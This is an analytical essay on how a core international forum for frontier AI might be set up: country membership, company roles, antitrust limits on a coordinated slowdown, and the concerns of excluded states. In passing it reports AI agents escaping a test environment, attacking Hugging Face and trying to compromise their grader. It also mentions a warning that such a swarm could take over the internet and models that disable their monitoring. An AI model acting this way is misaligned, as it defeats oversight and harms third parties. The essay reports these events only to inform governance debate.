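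Britain's case depends on whether membership is based on where an AI company is located or who owns it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company that could move the work elsewhere. If membership depends on the parent company's nationality, Britain's best claim is its safety institute, which is one of the most capable. The British government also wants a leading role. According to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), prime minister Andy Burnham committed Britain to leading work on a global agreement in his speech to the UN General Assembly, and AI will be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

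If membership depended on having an AI developer, France would qualify because of Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework. That is a good reason to give members duties as well as set conditions for entry. President Macron's office has since published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which describes building safe and widely available advanced AI as a "common responsibility".

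The question of ownership comes up again with computers in the Gulf states. A large data centre in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh adds to its host country's share of computing power even if an American company rents every chip in it. The host has real control because it can cut off the electricity, but it may not know what its tenant is training. The memo includes the United Arab Emirates and omits Saudi Arabia. The Emirates have G42, a Seoul signatory, but if location is what matters, a few new data centres could put Saudi Arabia level with them.

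India fails every rule in the table unless it has 1% of the computing power. Under the memo's criteria, its claim would rest mainly on talent, which is hard to assign to a country because researchers move. An Indian engineer in California, for example, adds to America's concentration of experts. India's market gives it a better argument for membership. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) suggests that the United States and China will compete for customers, which could give emerging technological powers such as India some leverage over both. However, none of the memo's four criteria covers a country's importance as a customer.

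### Two members

The smallest possible forum would include only the United States and China, and Trump already talks as though no other country mattered. Global Times' *What can China-US cooperation contribute* (2026) makes a more considered case that dialogue between the two reduces miscalculation and gives other countries a stable setting in which to cooperate on technology, while regional organisations raise their own members' concerns. Global Times is a state newspaper, so the article partly reflects how the Chinese government would like others to see the dialogue. The argument is still fair, because a crisis between the two powers would endanger everyone.

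The Tribune objects that a channel between Washington and Beijing "does nothing to verify, standardise or include". The complaint about verification should worry supporters of a two-member forum most. American and Chinese inspectors could visit declared data centres in each other's countries without outside help. But to find undeclared ones, they would want to know where the chips went, and much of that information is in Taiwan. They would also need the cooperation of any third country where a company might build.

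### A like-minded group without China

Chatham House reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called in October 2026 for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern secure, democratic technology. Governments that trust each other can begin at once. They already have a network of safety institutes to build on, and they can share details of a dangerous flaw that they would never disclose in front of a rival. The eleven participants in the leaders' session at Bletchley were a group of this kind. The memo's list includes all eleven, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates.

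It is unclear whether "like-minded" still includes the United States. Chatham House places Solomon's speech in the context of both American and Chinese dominance. At the UN Security Council in September, US science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. If the United States stayed out as well as China, a group of every other country would have only a tenth of the computing power in large clusters.

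Even if the United States joined, the group would have no control over Chinese developers. The Indian Express calls China the only country besides the United States with real frontier capability. It adds that Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, where rules for Western developers do not cover them. A group of like-minded countries could still improve its own members' testing, and might reasonably decide that this alone was worthwhile.

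The forum's founders might struggle to admit China later, even once the forum was running well. Shortly before the Paris summit, Dennis and colleagues wrote that the summit series was the only international AI forum, apart from the UN, in which China considered itself a founding member. China occasionally attends G7 and OECD meetings but does not accept either body as a legitimate place to govern the world's AI. It would probably respond the same way to a core forum that wrote its rules first and invited China afterwards, especially now that it has founded an organisation of its own.

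### About sixteen, with China

Velasco and colleagues' list would put the United States and China in a group with some of the main suppliers and testers. Dennis and colleagues argue for this combination of powers at greater length, but four of the five also signed the memo, so the two texts are not independent support for it. Dennis and colleagues think the UN brings China into dialogue with other countries but is a poor place for major powers to work out detailed technical agreements, and that the summits would risk becoming pointless without the United States and China.

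The Indian Express argues for including rivals, using an example from cybersecurity. In 2004 the UN convened a small Group of Governmental Experts on state behaviour in cyberspace. By 2015 the group had agreed on eleven voluntary norms, such as not attacking another country's critical infrastructure. It deadlocked in its 2016–17 round, and in 2018 the General Assembly set up both a new expert group backed by the United States and a working group sponsored by Russia and open to every member. Both groups reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021. The newspaper concludes that countries can reach norms by consensus only if the main adversaries take part, and that a decade-long process is too slow for AI.

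The example supports the first conclusion fairly well, but it should temper hopes for a small forum. The rivals took part in the 2017 talks and still could not agree on how the law of self-defence applied. The norms are still voluntary. Today's permanent UN mechanism succeeded the open working group rather than the expert group, so a small forum might not outlast a broad one.

The memo's sixteen members are the United States, ten of its treaty allies, the EU, and only four others: China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They include the whole G7. Given Track 1's power over hosts and agendas, a Chinese diplomat could easily see the group as an expanded G7. China might stay away or insist on unanimous decisions, which would probably weaken whatever the forum agreed. Adding Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa would make the membership more balanced, but also quite similar to the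 G20's.

### What middle powers could bring or withhold

Middle powers are countries with considerable wealth or influence that cannot compete on their own with the United States or China. On 21 September 2026, leaders of twenty countries and the EU issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing by evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

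Eight of the sixteen governments on the memo's list signed at the launch: Australia, Canada, the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Ireland, Kenya and Türkiye, three of the thirteen left off the memo's list, also signed. The other ten signatories, including Norway, Finland and South Africa, had neither attended Bletchley nor appeared on the list. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Italy, Japan and South Korea did not sign at the launch. A list of the governments most willing to call for control would therefore differ greatly from a list of the most capable.

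Kenya's exclusion from the memo's list is particularly hard to defend, because Kenya attended Bletchley, helped to found the safety institutes' network and signed the September call. If the founders of a core forum wanted an African member, they could admit Kenya on that record, without a regional quota.

The signatories want an institution that originates in the UN and has a wider membership than a core forum. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his support by saying that the risks cross borders and that governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. His reasoning supports giving countries a say in the rules, and a closed group that included Singapore would still leave its neighbours without one.

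PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for middle powers to pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and set up common systems for reporting incidents. A core forum would benefit from all three. By working together before the Geneva summit, these countries could also arrive with agreed limits on frontier development, which a host would find hard to drop from the agenda unnoticed.

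LaForge and Orr's stronger suggestion is that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members could admit an AI company's products only if it met agreed requirements, including testing before release and independent audits. A company might ignore one small country but would find it hard to give up all of these customers. The threat works better against companies that sell access to their models than against those that publish them, because people in a closed market can still download a published model.

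A government whose hospitals and tax offices run on an American AI model would also hurt itself by carrying out a threat to ban that model, and the company knows this. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that middle powers can together preserve a meaningful degree of choice even though none can match the United States or China. The two views are compatible. Dependence weakens a threat by one country, but a joint threat is more believable if the countries making it can switch to another supplier. Middle powers therefore have a reason to act before they become more dependent.

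The Netherlands has a different kind of leverage through ASML, since nobody can build the most advanced chip factories without its machines. But withholding them would affect new factories and do little about chips already in use. Threatening to withhold them to get a seat would also anger the governments whose cooperation the forum most needs. Middle powers would probably gain more by offering testing and information from the start and saving access to their markets as leverage for later.

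### A membership that can change

Any membership list that founders fix now will become outdated, as the company list from Bletchley quickly did. The UK government's record of the leaders' session in November 2023 includes Inflection AI, which lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft within five months. It includes no Chinese company, yet by early 2026 China's Moonshot had nearly caught up with GPT-5. A country's standing in AI changes more slowly than a start-up's, but a country can build data centres in a couple of years, and a new government can close a safety institute much faster.

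The periodic review that Velasco and colleagues recommend is sensible but leaves nearly everything open. A usable rule would first have to define what is measured and who measures it. Suppose a country qualified if one of its developers was no more than six months behind the leading models. China would have qualified on DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro, which implied a two-month lag, but not on CAISI's estimate of eight months. No government will let its rival's testing agency decide whether it gets a seat, so the members would need a jointly run test or an outside body they all accept.

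The rule should also settle three recurring disputes in advance: whether a developer belongs to the country of its parent company or of its laboratory, whether a data centre counts toward its host country or its tenant's, and whether the EU's seat replaces those of its member states. If the EU's seat does replace them, the memo's sixteen become eleven and Europe's share looks much less excessive, though France and Germany would resist.

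Admitting countries based on their AI capability rewards them for building the systems that the forum exists to control. A government that wanted a seat would have a reason to subsidise a frontier developer, and one that closed a dangerous project might lose its seat. The founders could avoid this by also admitting countries that fund a capable testing institute, report incidents and open their data centres to inspection, whether or not they build advanced AI. A member that gave up frontier development under an agreement would keep its seat.

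Someone must then decide on each application. If existing members can veto newcomers, the United States and China could each keep out the other's partners. Automatic entry for any country that meets the criteria would avoid this, but the two leading powers may refuse to join a body whose membership they cannot control. Admission by a large majority vote, with published reasons for each refusal, is a plausible compromise. Reviewing members every year or so would suit the pace of the technology. A member might lose its seat only after failing two reviews in a row, so that one weak model would not be enough to remove a country.

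A core forum would need rules for leaving. The United States did not join the Paris statement but came back a year later, and the forum should expect its members to leave and return too. Since one departure could end an agreement to hold back development, members would want several months' notice and continued inspections during that time. A departing government would also still know what it had learned about other members' models and weaknesses, even if the founders required it to keep those secrets. The founders would therefore be wise to decide before the first meeting which secrets to share with all members and which to share only with those that need them.

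## What role companies would have

After choosing which governments to admit, the founders would have to decide what role, if any, to give the companies that build advanced AI. A company could be a *full member*, which helps set the agenda and has a say in decisions. It could be an *observer*, which attends and usually speaks but has no say in decisions. It could be a *witness*, which attends only when governments call it to answer questions. Or it could have no seat, and governments would deal with it through their own laws.

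Velasco and colleagues are inconsistent about whether companies would be members or observers. In their summary, they propose adding the leading laboratories to Track 1, or making them observers if only countries can be members. They later describe the companies as observers from the start. In their final recommendations, they put the companies alongside governments in a group that meets for "in-depth discussions and decision-making".

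The choice would matter as soon as the forum began work, because Track 1's steering committee can propose countries for Track 2. If the laboratories were members, OpenAI could have a say in whether Kenya joined Track 2. This is probably unintended, since the paper also says that the track's countries would decide its agenda. But the paper also warns of the opposite failure, that a steering committee can be ineffective if its non-governmental members are only there for show.

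### What companies would bring

Governments cannot see much of what they need to know from outside a company. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* illustrates this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. Training a more capable model is more like an underground test, because a data centre doing it looks the same from outside as one answering everyday questions.

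Companies also control the systems, so a foreign ministry can ask for a pause in training, but only the developer can carry it out. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI paused part of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

The third argument for giving companies a seat is that they can commit themselves directly. Velasco thought the Seoul commitments "simply could not have occurred" in a forum more centred on governments, such as the G7 or G20. That overstates the case, because companies can make promises wherever a government asks for them, as they did when they made voluntary commitments to a single government at the White House.

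In September 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading companies, itself asked for coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

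His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so the evaluators can check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

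Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The companies were therefore more willing than the two governments whose consent matters most, and giving the companies seats would not change that.

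Amodei's plan also gives companies a smaller role than it first appears to. Companies are inspected in the first step and are parties to an agreement in the second. In the third step, the one that includes China, governments negotiate.

More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies made a similar request in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief reported that the signatories included Amodei, chief scientists and company co-founders. It also reported complaints that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop on its own. But a company that stopped alone would mostly hand its lead to a competitor.

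The letter also suggests that governments should hear from more than chief executives. A safety researcher may know about a failed test that the company's delegation would rather not mention. A company with a seat picks its own representatives, but a forum that calls witnesses can hear from such people, provided that its members protect them from being fired.

Excluding companies from a core forum would not cut off their access to its members, because executives already meet leaders without any formal role, as they did over lunch at the G7's Évian summit. These meetings are useful to both sides, but outsiders have little chance of learning what anyone asked for. A formal role with published rules might be easier to monitor.

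### Who would write the rules

The economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit, which is the idea behind the term *regulatory capture*. Capture doesn't require bribery or even bad faith. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation on 2 June 2026, a day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. Altman met congressional leaders the same week. Washington was looking for an approach, and OpenAI had a complete one ready. The small staff of a new forum would be just as tempted to start from a company's draft.

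The companies also have a lot of money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown. Amodei may be sincere, but a limit that applied to everyone could also preserve his company's lead. Governments would have to judge the proposal on its merits, whatever his motives.

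Disclosure is the simplest protection. The forum could publish every company's written submissions, along with details of the company's lobbying and its financial interest in the subject under discussion. Governments would draft the rules without companies present, then publish the draft for public comment. These protections would still fail if no official understood the technology well enough to challenge a company's submissions, so members would need their own technical staff.

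Companies that do not attend have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that a small group of "commercially aligned companies" must not write the rules, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Cohere has its own reasons to object, since its safety framework came last in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues. But the concern is real because, as the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes it.

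The article's example is Project Glasswing, a consortium in which Anthropic used one of its models to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members shared technical information and had exclusive access to the model. The purpose was defensive, but companies outside the consortium missed out on both a security and a commercial advantage.

Company seats would also affect the balance between countries. Most of the Seoul signatories were American, so a forum that chose companies by capability would probably include several American ones. The Chinese government could fairly ask for as many seats for Chinese developers, including some that have never published a safety framework. This is easier to settle if companies are observers, because governments care less about the number of seats when those seats carry no vote.

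Recusal, which means leaving the room when a decision affects one's own interests, works well when governments are judging a particular model. The rule would have to cover investors too. Microsoft, for instance, owns about 27% of OpenAI, so like OpenAI it should not help judge Anthropic's models. Recusal works less well for general rules, because every developer has an interest in a limit on development and all of them would have to leave. Governments should discuss those rules in separate sessions instead.

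### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements between businesses that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or produce less. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause the same way, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

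Safety might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bids by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead concedes that a court might see catastrophic risks from AI differently. But a company that relied on this could face years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could also sue, even if the federal government chose not to.

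The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models. They all resume after meeting defined safety thresholds.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but no company can count on the others to pause too. A formal contract between them would carry much more legal risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor would fall somewhere in between. Duties to notify each other, verify a pause and punish anyone who breaks it would make the pause work, but they are also good evidence of an unlawful agreement.

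Other specialists are less worried about antitrust law. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* cites David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe help competition and are lawful. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so.

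These views conflict less than they seem to, because talking about safety is different from agreeing on a pace of development. In 2014, the US antitrust authorities said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that a useful model for warnings about threats and flaws, but says it does not necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies could therefore do a good deal in a core forum without an antitrust exemption, but they would probably need one to agree among themselves to slow down.

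Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad waiver that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The phrase "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who suspects that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption want to keep out challengers. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request "a ruse" in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

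European law also limits what companies could agree on in a core forum. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for cooperating on emissions technology and then agreeing not to do better than the law required. AI companies could make the same mistake if they set a common safety standard and also agreed not to exceed it. The forum should therefore set minimum standards and leave every company free to do more.

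Governments could avoid much of the competition-law problem by setting the limit themselves. Felstead explains that if a statute required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, a company that obeyed it would not be conspiring with anyone. Governments could question the companies, agree on the threshold among themselves, and then each enact it at home. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a statute soon. Until it does, a government official's presence at a meeting between companies would not by itself make their agreement lawful.

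### What the White House accord binds

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator will each check that this monitoring works, and a committee of the company's board will oversee the process and make sure any problems get fixed.

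The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to pass the reports to a government. The accord also sets no limit on the pace of development, whereas the Seoul commitments at least required a company to describe a risk that would make it hold a model back.

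The accord covers only the companies that signed it. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, and no Chinese company signed.

The accord still gives outsiders something to measure the companies against. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the companies' commitment to the controls whether or not the law requires them. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, and they accept that turning the measures into law may make sense later. A small forum of American companies may therefore produce standards before governments create a core forum of their own. That core forum would then need a way to examine those standards, even if it gave the companies no seat.

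Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has argued that companies have a strong reason to fix their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product. That incentive works for faults that customers notice and suffer from themselves. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing, so customers had no chance to reject it. Companies need some other reason to take care when people other than their customers would be harmed.

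A duty to report could be part of that reason. In return for attending, a company would have to tell the forum about any serious incident within a fixed number of days, publish its auditor's main conclusions, and warn the government of any country affected, such as Australia in the case of its health data portal.

The forum could penalize a company only by withdrawing its seat, which might not matter to a company whose executives can still meet with presidents. Most of the original Seoul signatories fell short of their commitments at the deadline, without obvious consequences. National law would therefore need to back the duty with fines like those California can impose under SB-53.

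### Who would check the companies

A forum of only governments and companies would be multi-stakeholder in only the loosest sense, and it would be much weaker than one that included researchers and civil society. Developers and the governments that tax them both gain financially when the AI industry grows. If nobody else attends, there may be no one present who has both the knowledge to contradict a company and a reason to do so. People who would bear the risks without sharing in the profits would have no representative.

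Independent evaluators could supply the knowledge. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 1,200 agents that had escaped their test environment. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to compromise the system grading them. METR investigated after the attack, but the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes might notice such behaviour while a company is still training the model.

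Amodei compares the evaluators whom AI companies admit to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks. But a bank's supervisors work for a public authority that can punish the bank, while an evaluator whom a company admits voluntarily may have to leave if the company changes its mind. Amodei accepts at least part of this point, because he wants governments to require every frontier developer to admit evaluators.

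Some critics doubt that the evaluators would be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article hostile to Amodei's whole plan, says that METR takes part of its funding from a charity whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. It also says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Although a financial connection does not prove that an evaluator's findings are wrong, a firm has an obvious reason to avoid upsetting a client that pays it $1 billion.

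A core forum could reduce this problem by collecting a fee from every developer and paying the evaluators itself. It would assign evaluators to companies, rotate them every few years and receive their reports directly. The company could remove trade secrets from a report before publication, but not safety findings.

Even excellent evaluators, who can find out whether a model tried to escape from its test environment, have no special authority to say how much risk the public should accept. Researchers and civil-society groups therefore need at least the same status as the companies. If developers attend a session as observers and see a draft, these groups should be able to do the same. For sensitive details, such as an unfixed security flaw, the forum could admit a few independent experts under the same secrecy rules as the companies' staff.

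### Which role fits which task

The right role depends on whether a company is mainly supplying knowledge or helping to decide something that affects its own profits:

| Task | Suitable role for companies | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Observer in technical sessions | Favouring tests that suit its own models |
| Incident warnings | Observer with a duty to report | Playing down its own failures |
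| Defence against misuse | Observer that shares flaws and repairs | Reserving protection for its own customers |
| Pacing development | Witness | Setting limits that preserve its lead |
| Verification | Witness, and subject of inspection | Judging its own compliance |
| Access to benefits | Witness, then supplier | Steering new countries toward its products |
| Agenda, membership and penalties | No seat | Choosing its own regulators |

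None of the seven tasks requires companies to have a vote. Giving them a seat helps most with the first three, because engineers from several developers can compare tests or repair a flaw faster than diplomats can. In the other four, a company would be helping to decide its own obligations or who may buy from it.

Some meetings will move from one kind of task to another. Suppose engineers from three companies are helping governments understand a newly discovered way for a model to disable its monitoring. Once the governments understand it, somebody will ask whether a fourth company should postpone releasing a model with the same weakness. The chair should then ask the three companies' engineers to leave. The fourth company's engineers should stay only to answer questions, and the governments should decide after they have left.

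## The objections of those left outside

Most of the world's governments would be absent when a core forum decided such a case. Velasco and colleagues' list has ten countries from outside the EU, and the EU's seat would represent its 27 members. That leaves 156 of the UN's 193 member states without a seat. Some of their objections are about fairness and would apply even if the forum did its job perfectly. Other critics expect the forum to do its job badly because of who is missing.

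### Consent to risk

The argument from consent starts with a principle most people accept in ordinary life, that those who face a serious danger created by others should have some say in how much of it they face. The dangers of advanced AI cross borders. A core forum would decide how much danger was acceptable, for instance by setting the threshold at which a developer must hold a model back, and people in excluded countries would have to live with its decision.

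The best-known evidence of exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body, an expert group. The report examined seven major AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them.

Governments outside the seven initiatives have since taken part in more talks. If 118 countries belonged to none of the initiatives, the other 75 UN members belonged to at least one. The New Delhi Declaration has now been endorsed by 89 countries, so at least 14 of the 118 must have endorsed it. Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Dialogue in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so at least 88 of the 118 must have attended. These minimums assume that every country counted is a UN member.

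But attending a two-day discussion or endorsing a voluntary text differs from belonging to a body that prepares rules. Measured by membership in such bodies, little may have changed. A core forum with the memo's sixteen members would leave out more countries than were outside all seven earlier initiatives.

Supporters of a core forum can reply that developers already train and release models without asking countries such as Ghana or Peru for their consent, and would continue to do so without the forum. If a small group makes a catastrophe less likely, outsiders are safer even if nobody consulted them.

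The reply holds as long as the forum only reduces risk. A forum that sets a threshold also decides which risks are worth running, and people with different stakes could reasonably disagree. A country that builds no AI shares the danger of a risky release but earns none of the profit, so it may want a stricter limit. Another country may want a looser one because a pause would delay a cheap medical model that its clinics need. The forum's members could not infer either country's preference from their own interests.

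In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to the UN's consultation, the Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil-society groups, asked for agreed "AI red lines", meaning uses of AI that governments should treat as unacceptable. It also asked for money for capacity-building, which means developing the skills, institutions and equipment a country needs to use and govern AI. A plan that let these outsiders discuss AI's benefits but left its limits to others would ignore their request for red lines.

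A government's seat in any forum does not mean that its people have consented, and it does little to protect a dissident whom that government tracks with AI. In their statements for the Geneva meeting, the EU, Australia and Uruguay tied AI to international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan or Türkiye, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026).

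### Fair participation and good results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished *input legitimacy*, which a body earns by letting the people it affects take part, from *output legitimacy*, which it earns by solving their problems. Velasco and colleagues use "legitimacy" only in the first sense, so in Scharpf's terms their trade-off between legitimacy and results is partly a trade-off between two kinds of legitimacy.

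The UN Dialogue has a good claim to input legitimacy. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. But the Dialogue cannot impose obligations on anyone. Aneja and Gupta want it to succeed, yet they conclude that its present form falls short of what its less powerful participants need. They argue that another forum to discuss AI's harms is not enough, because researchers and affected communities have already documented many of them.

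The same openness makes agreement harder. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes this tension as central to any universal process.

A core forum would have to rely mainly on its results to persuade outsiders, who would find the best of those results hard to see. If members kept a dangerous model off the market, other countries would notice only that the model was late. They would have to take the members' word that it was dangerous, and the members might have good reasons to keep the evidence secret. A new forum would also have no results in its first years, when it would most need other governments to cooperate.

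Good results can make up for narrow participation when a question has a right answer. For example, whether a test detects that a model is hiding its abilities doesn't depend on the nationality of the engineers who designed it. But the question of how much risk the world should accept in return for faster medical research has no right answer. A core forum that moved from comparing tests to setting limits would therefore need a new source of legitimacy, even if its membership stayed the same.

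### What outsiders know

Another objection is that a small forum would miss dangers that its members never encounter. Supporters of such a forum should find this more troubling than the objection about consent, because if it is right, the forum would fail at its own task.

The UN panel found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text. This weakness affects more than the people who speak those languages, because anyone with a translation tool, including an attacker in Chicago or Paris, can put a harmful request into one of them. Members that tested models only in their own languages would remain exposed to such attacks.

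Other failures depend on the institutions around a model. Suppose a model sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a drug. A pharmacist at a large hospital may catch the mistake, but at a rural clinic with one nurse and no pharmacist, the patient may take the wrong dose. The model is the same in both places, so a laboratory test of the model alone would not reveal the difference.

A core forum could try to collect this knowledge without admitting more members. The safety institutes' network has already tested models in several languages, and its founding members include Kenya and Singapore. The forum could also pay testers in other countries and invite reports from hospitals, banks and election authorities. These measures would help a good deal.

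But whoever commissions the tests also chooses what to test for. If a core forum hired a team in Nairobi to check whether a model helps with cyberattacks in Swahili, the team might never get to report that mobile-payment fraud was the more urgent problem. Aneja and Gupta similarly want evidence from affected communities to help set the UN Dialogue's priorities, and they suggest replacing one-off consultations with permanent regional processes that have their own resources. Governments without a seat in a core forum would also have less reason to tell it about embarrassing incidents at home.

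The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes bringing some of the technical work into the broad forum through a common framework for evaluating frontier models. A hundred and sixty delegations could not design a good test in two days, but they could more plausibly agree on which languages, settings and kinds of harm a test should cover, and leave the design to specialists. Most of what outsiders know would be useful in deciding what to cover.

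### Subjects on both sides of the line

Dividing the work between two forums assumes that the subjects can be separated, but the memo concedes that its focus on advanced AI may create artificial divisions. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil-society groups in Geneva asked in a single list for prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats. A core forum would cover chemical and biological weapons but would probably leave manipulative design to another body, even though the groups believe governments should prohibit both.

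Four subjects show what a split would do:

| Subject | What depends on developers of advanced AI | What depends on wider policy | Likely owner after a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | How soon systems that can do more jobs appear | Training, taxes and unemployment benefits | Wide forum, though decisions on pacing would affect it |
| Concentration of power | Who can build and use the most capable models | Competition law, prices and access | Both, with conflicting aims |
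| Surveillance | Whether a model will help to track people | Police powers and privacy law | Possibly neither |
| Child protection | How a chatbot responds to a distressed user | Age limits, schools and parents | Both |

Governments are most eager to take up child protection. Part of it is a technical problem with advanced models. Brookings notes that the UN panel documented links between severe mental-health harms and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A safety institute could test for sycophancy before a model's release, but no test can settle whether a thirteen-year-old should be using the chatbot at all.

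The G7's leaders have already adopted a declaration on child protection, and the EU asked for the UN Dialogue to address it explicitly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges UN AI dialogue to unite global rules, avoid system clashes*. Moving advanced-AI safety to a separate forum is therefore unlikely to leave child protection neglected. The more likely problem is that the two forums would write overlapping rules for the same chatbots.

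Both forums might neglect surveillance. The United States and China, which would be the most important members of a core forum, both have large surveillance agencies and little reason to raise the subject. Aneja and Gupta found that the UN Dialogue, the existing wide forum, also largely left out domestic surveillance and AI in warfare. That omission happened without a split, but a split would give each forum an excuse to say that surveillance belonged to the other.

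The two forums could come into conflict over the concentration of computing power. CFG, a Brussels think tank, argued in its submission to the UN that the companies controlling the supply of advanced chips answer neither to the state that uses a model nor to the state that trains it. It wanted the Dialogue to treat this concentration as something to govern rather than leave to the market. But a core forum that had to verify a limit on development would find the same concentration useful for tracing chips. The wide forum might then try to reduce the concentration that the core forum relied on.

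The effects on work are easier to separate, because governments can decide on retraining and benefits without knowing how a model works. But if a core forum delayed a new generation of models by six months for security reasons, workers would also have six more months to prepare. Labour ministries would therefore have an interest in a decision they had no part in making.

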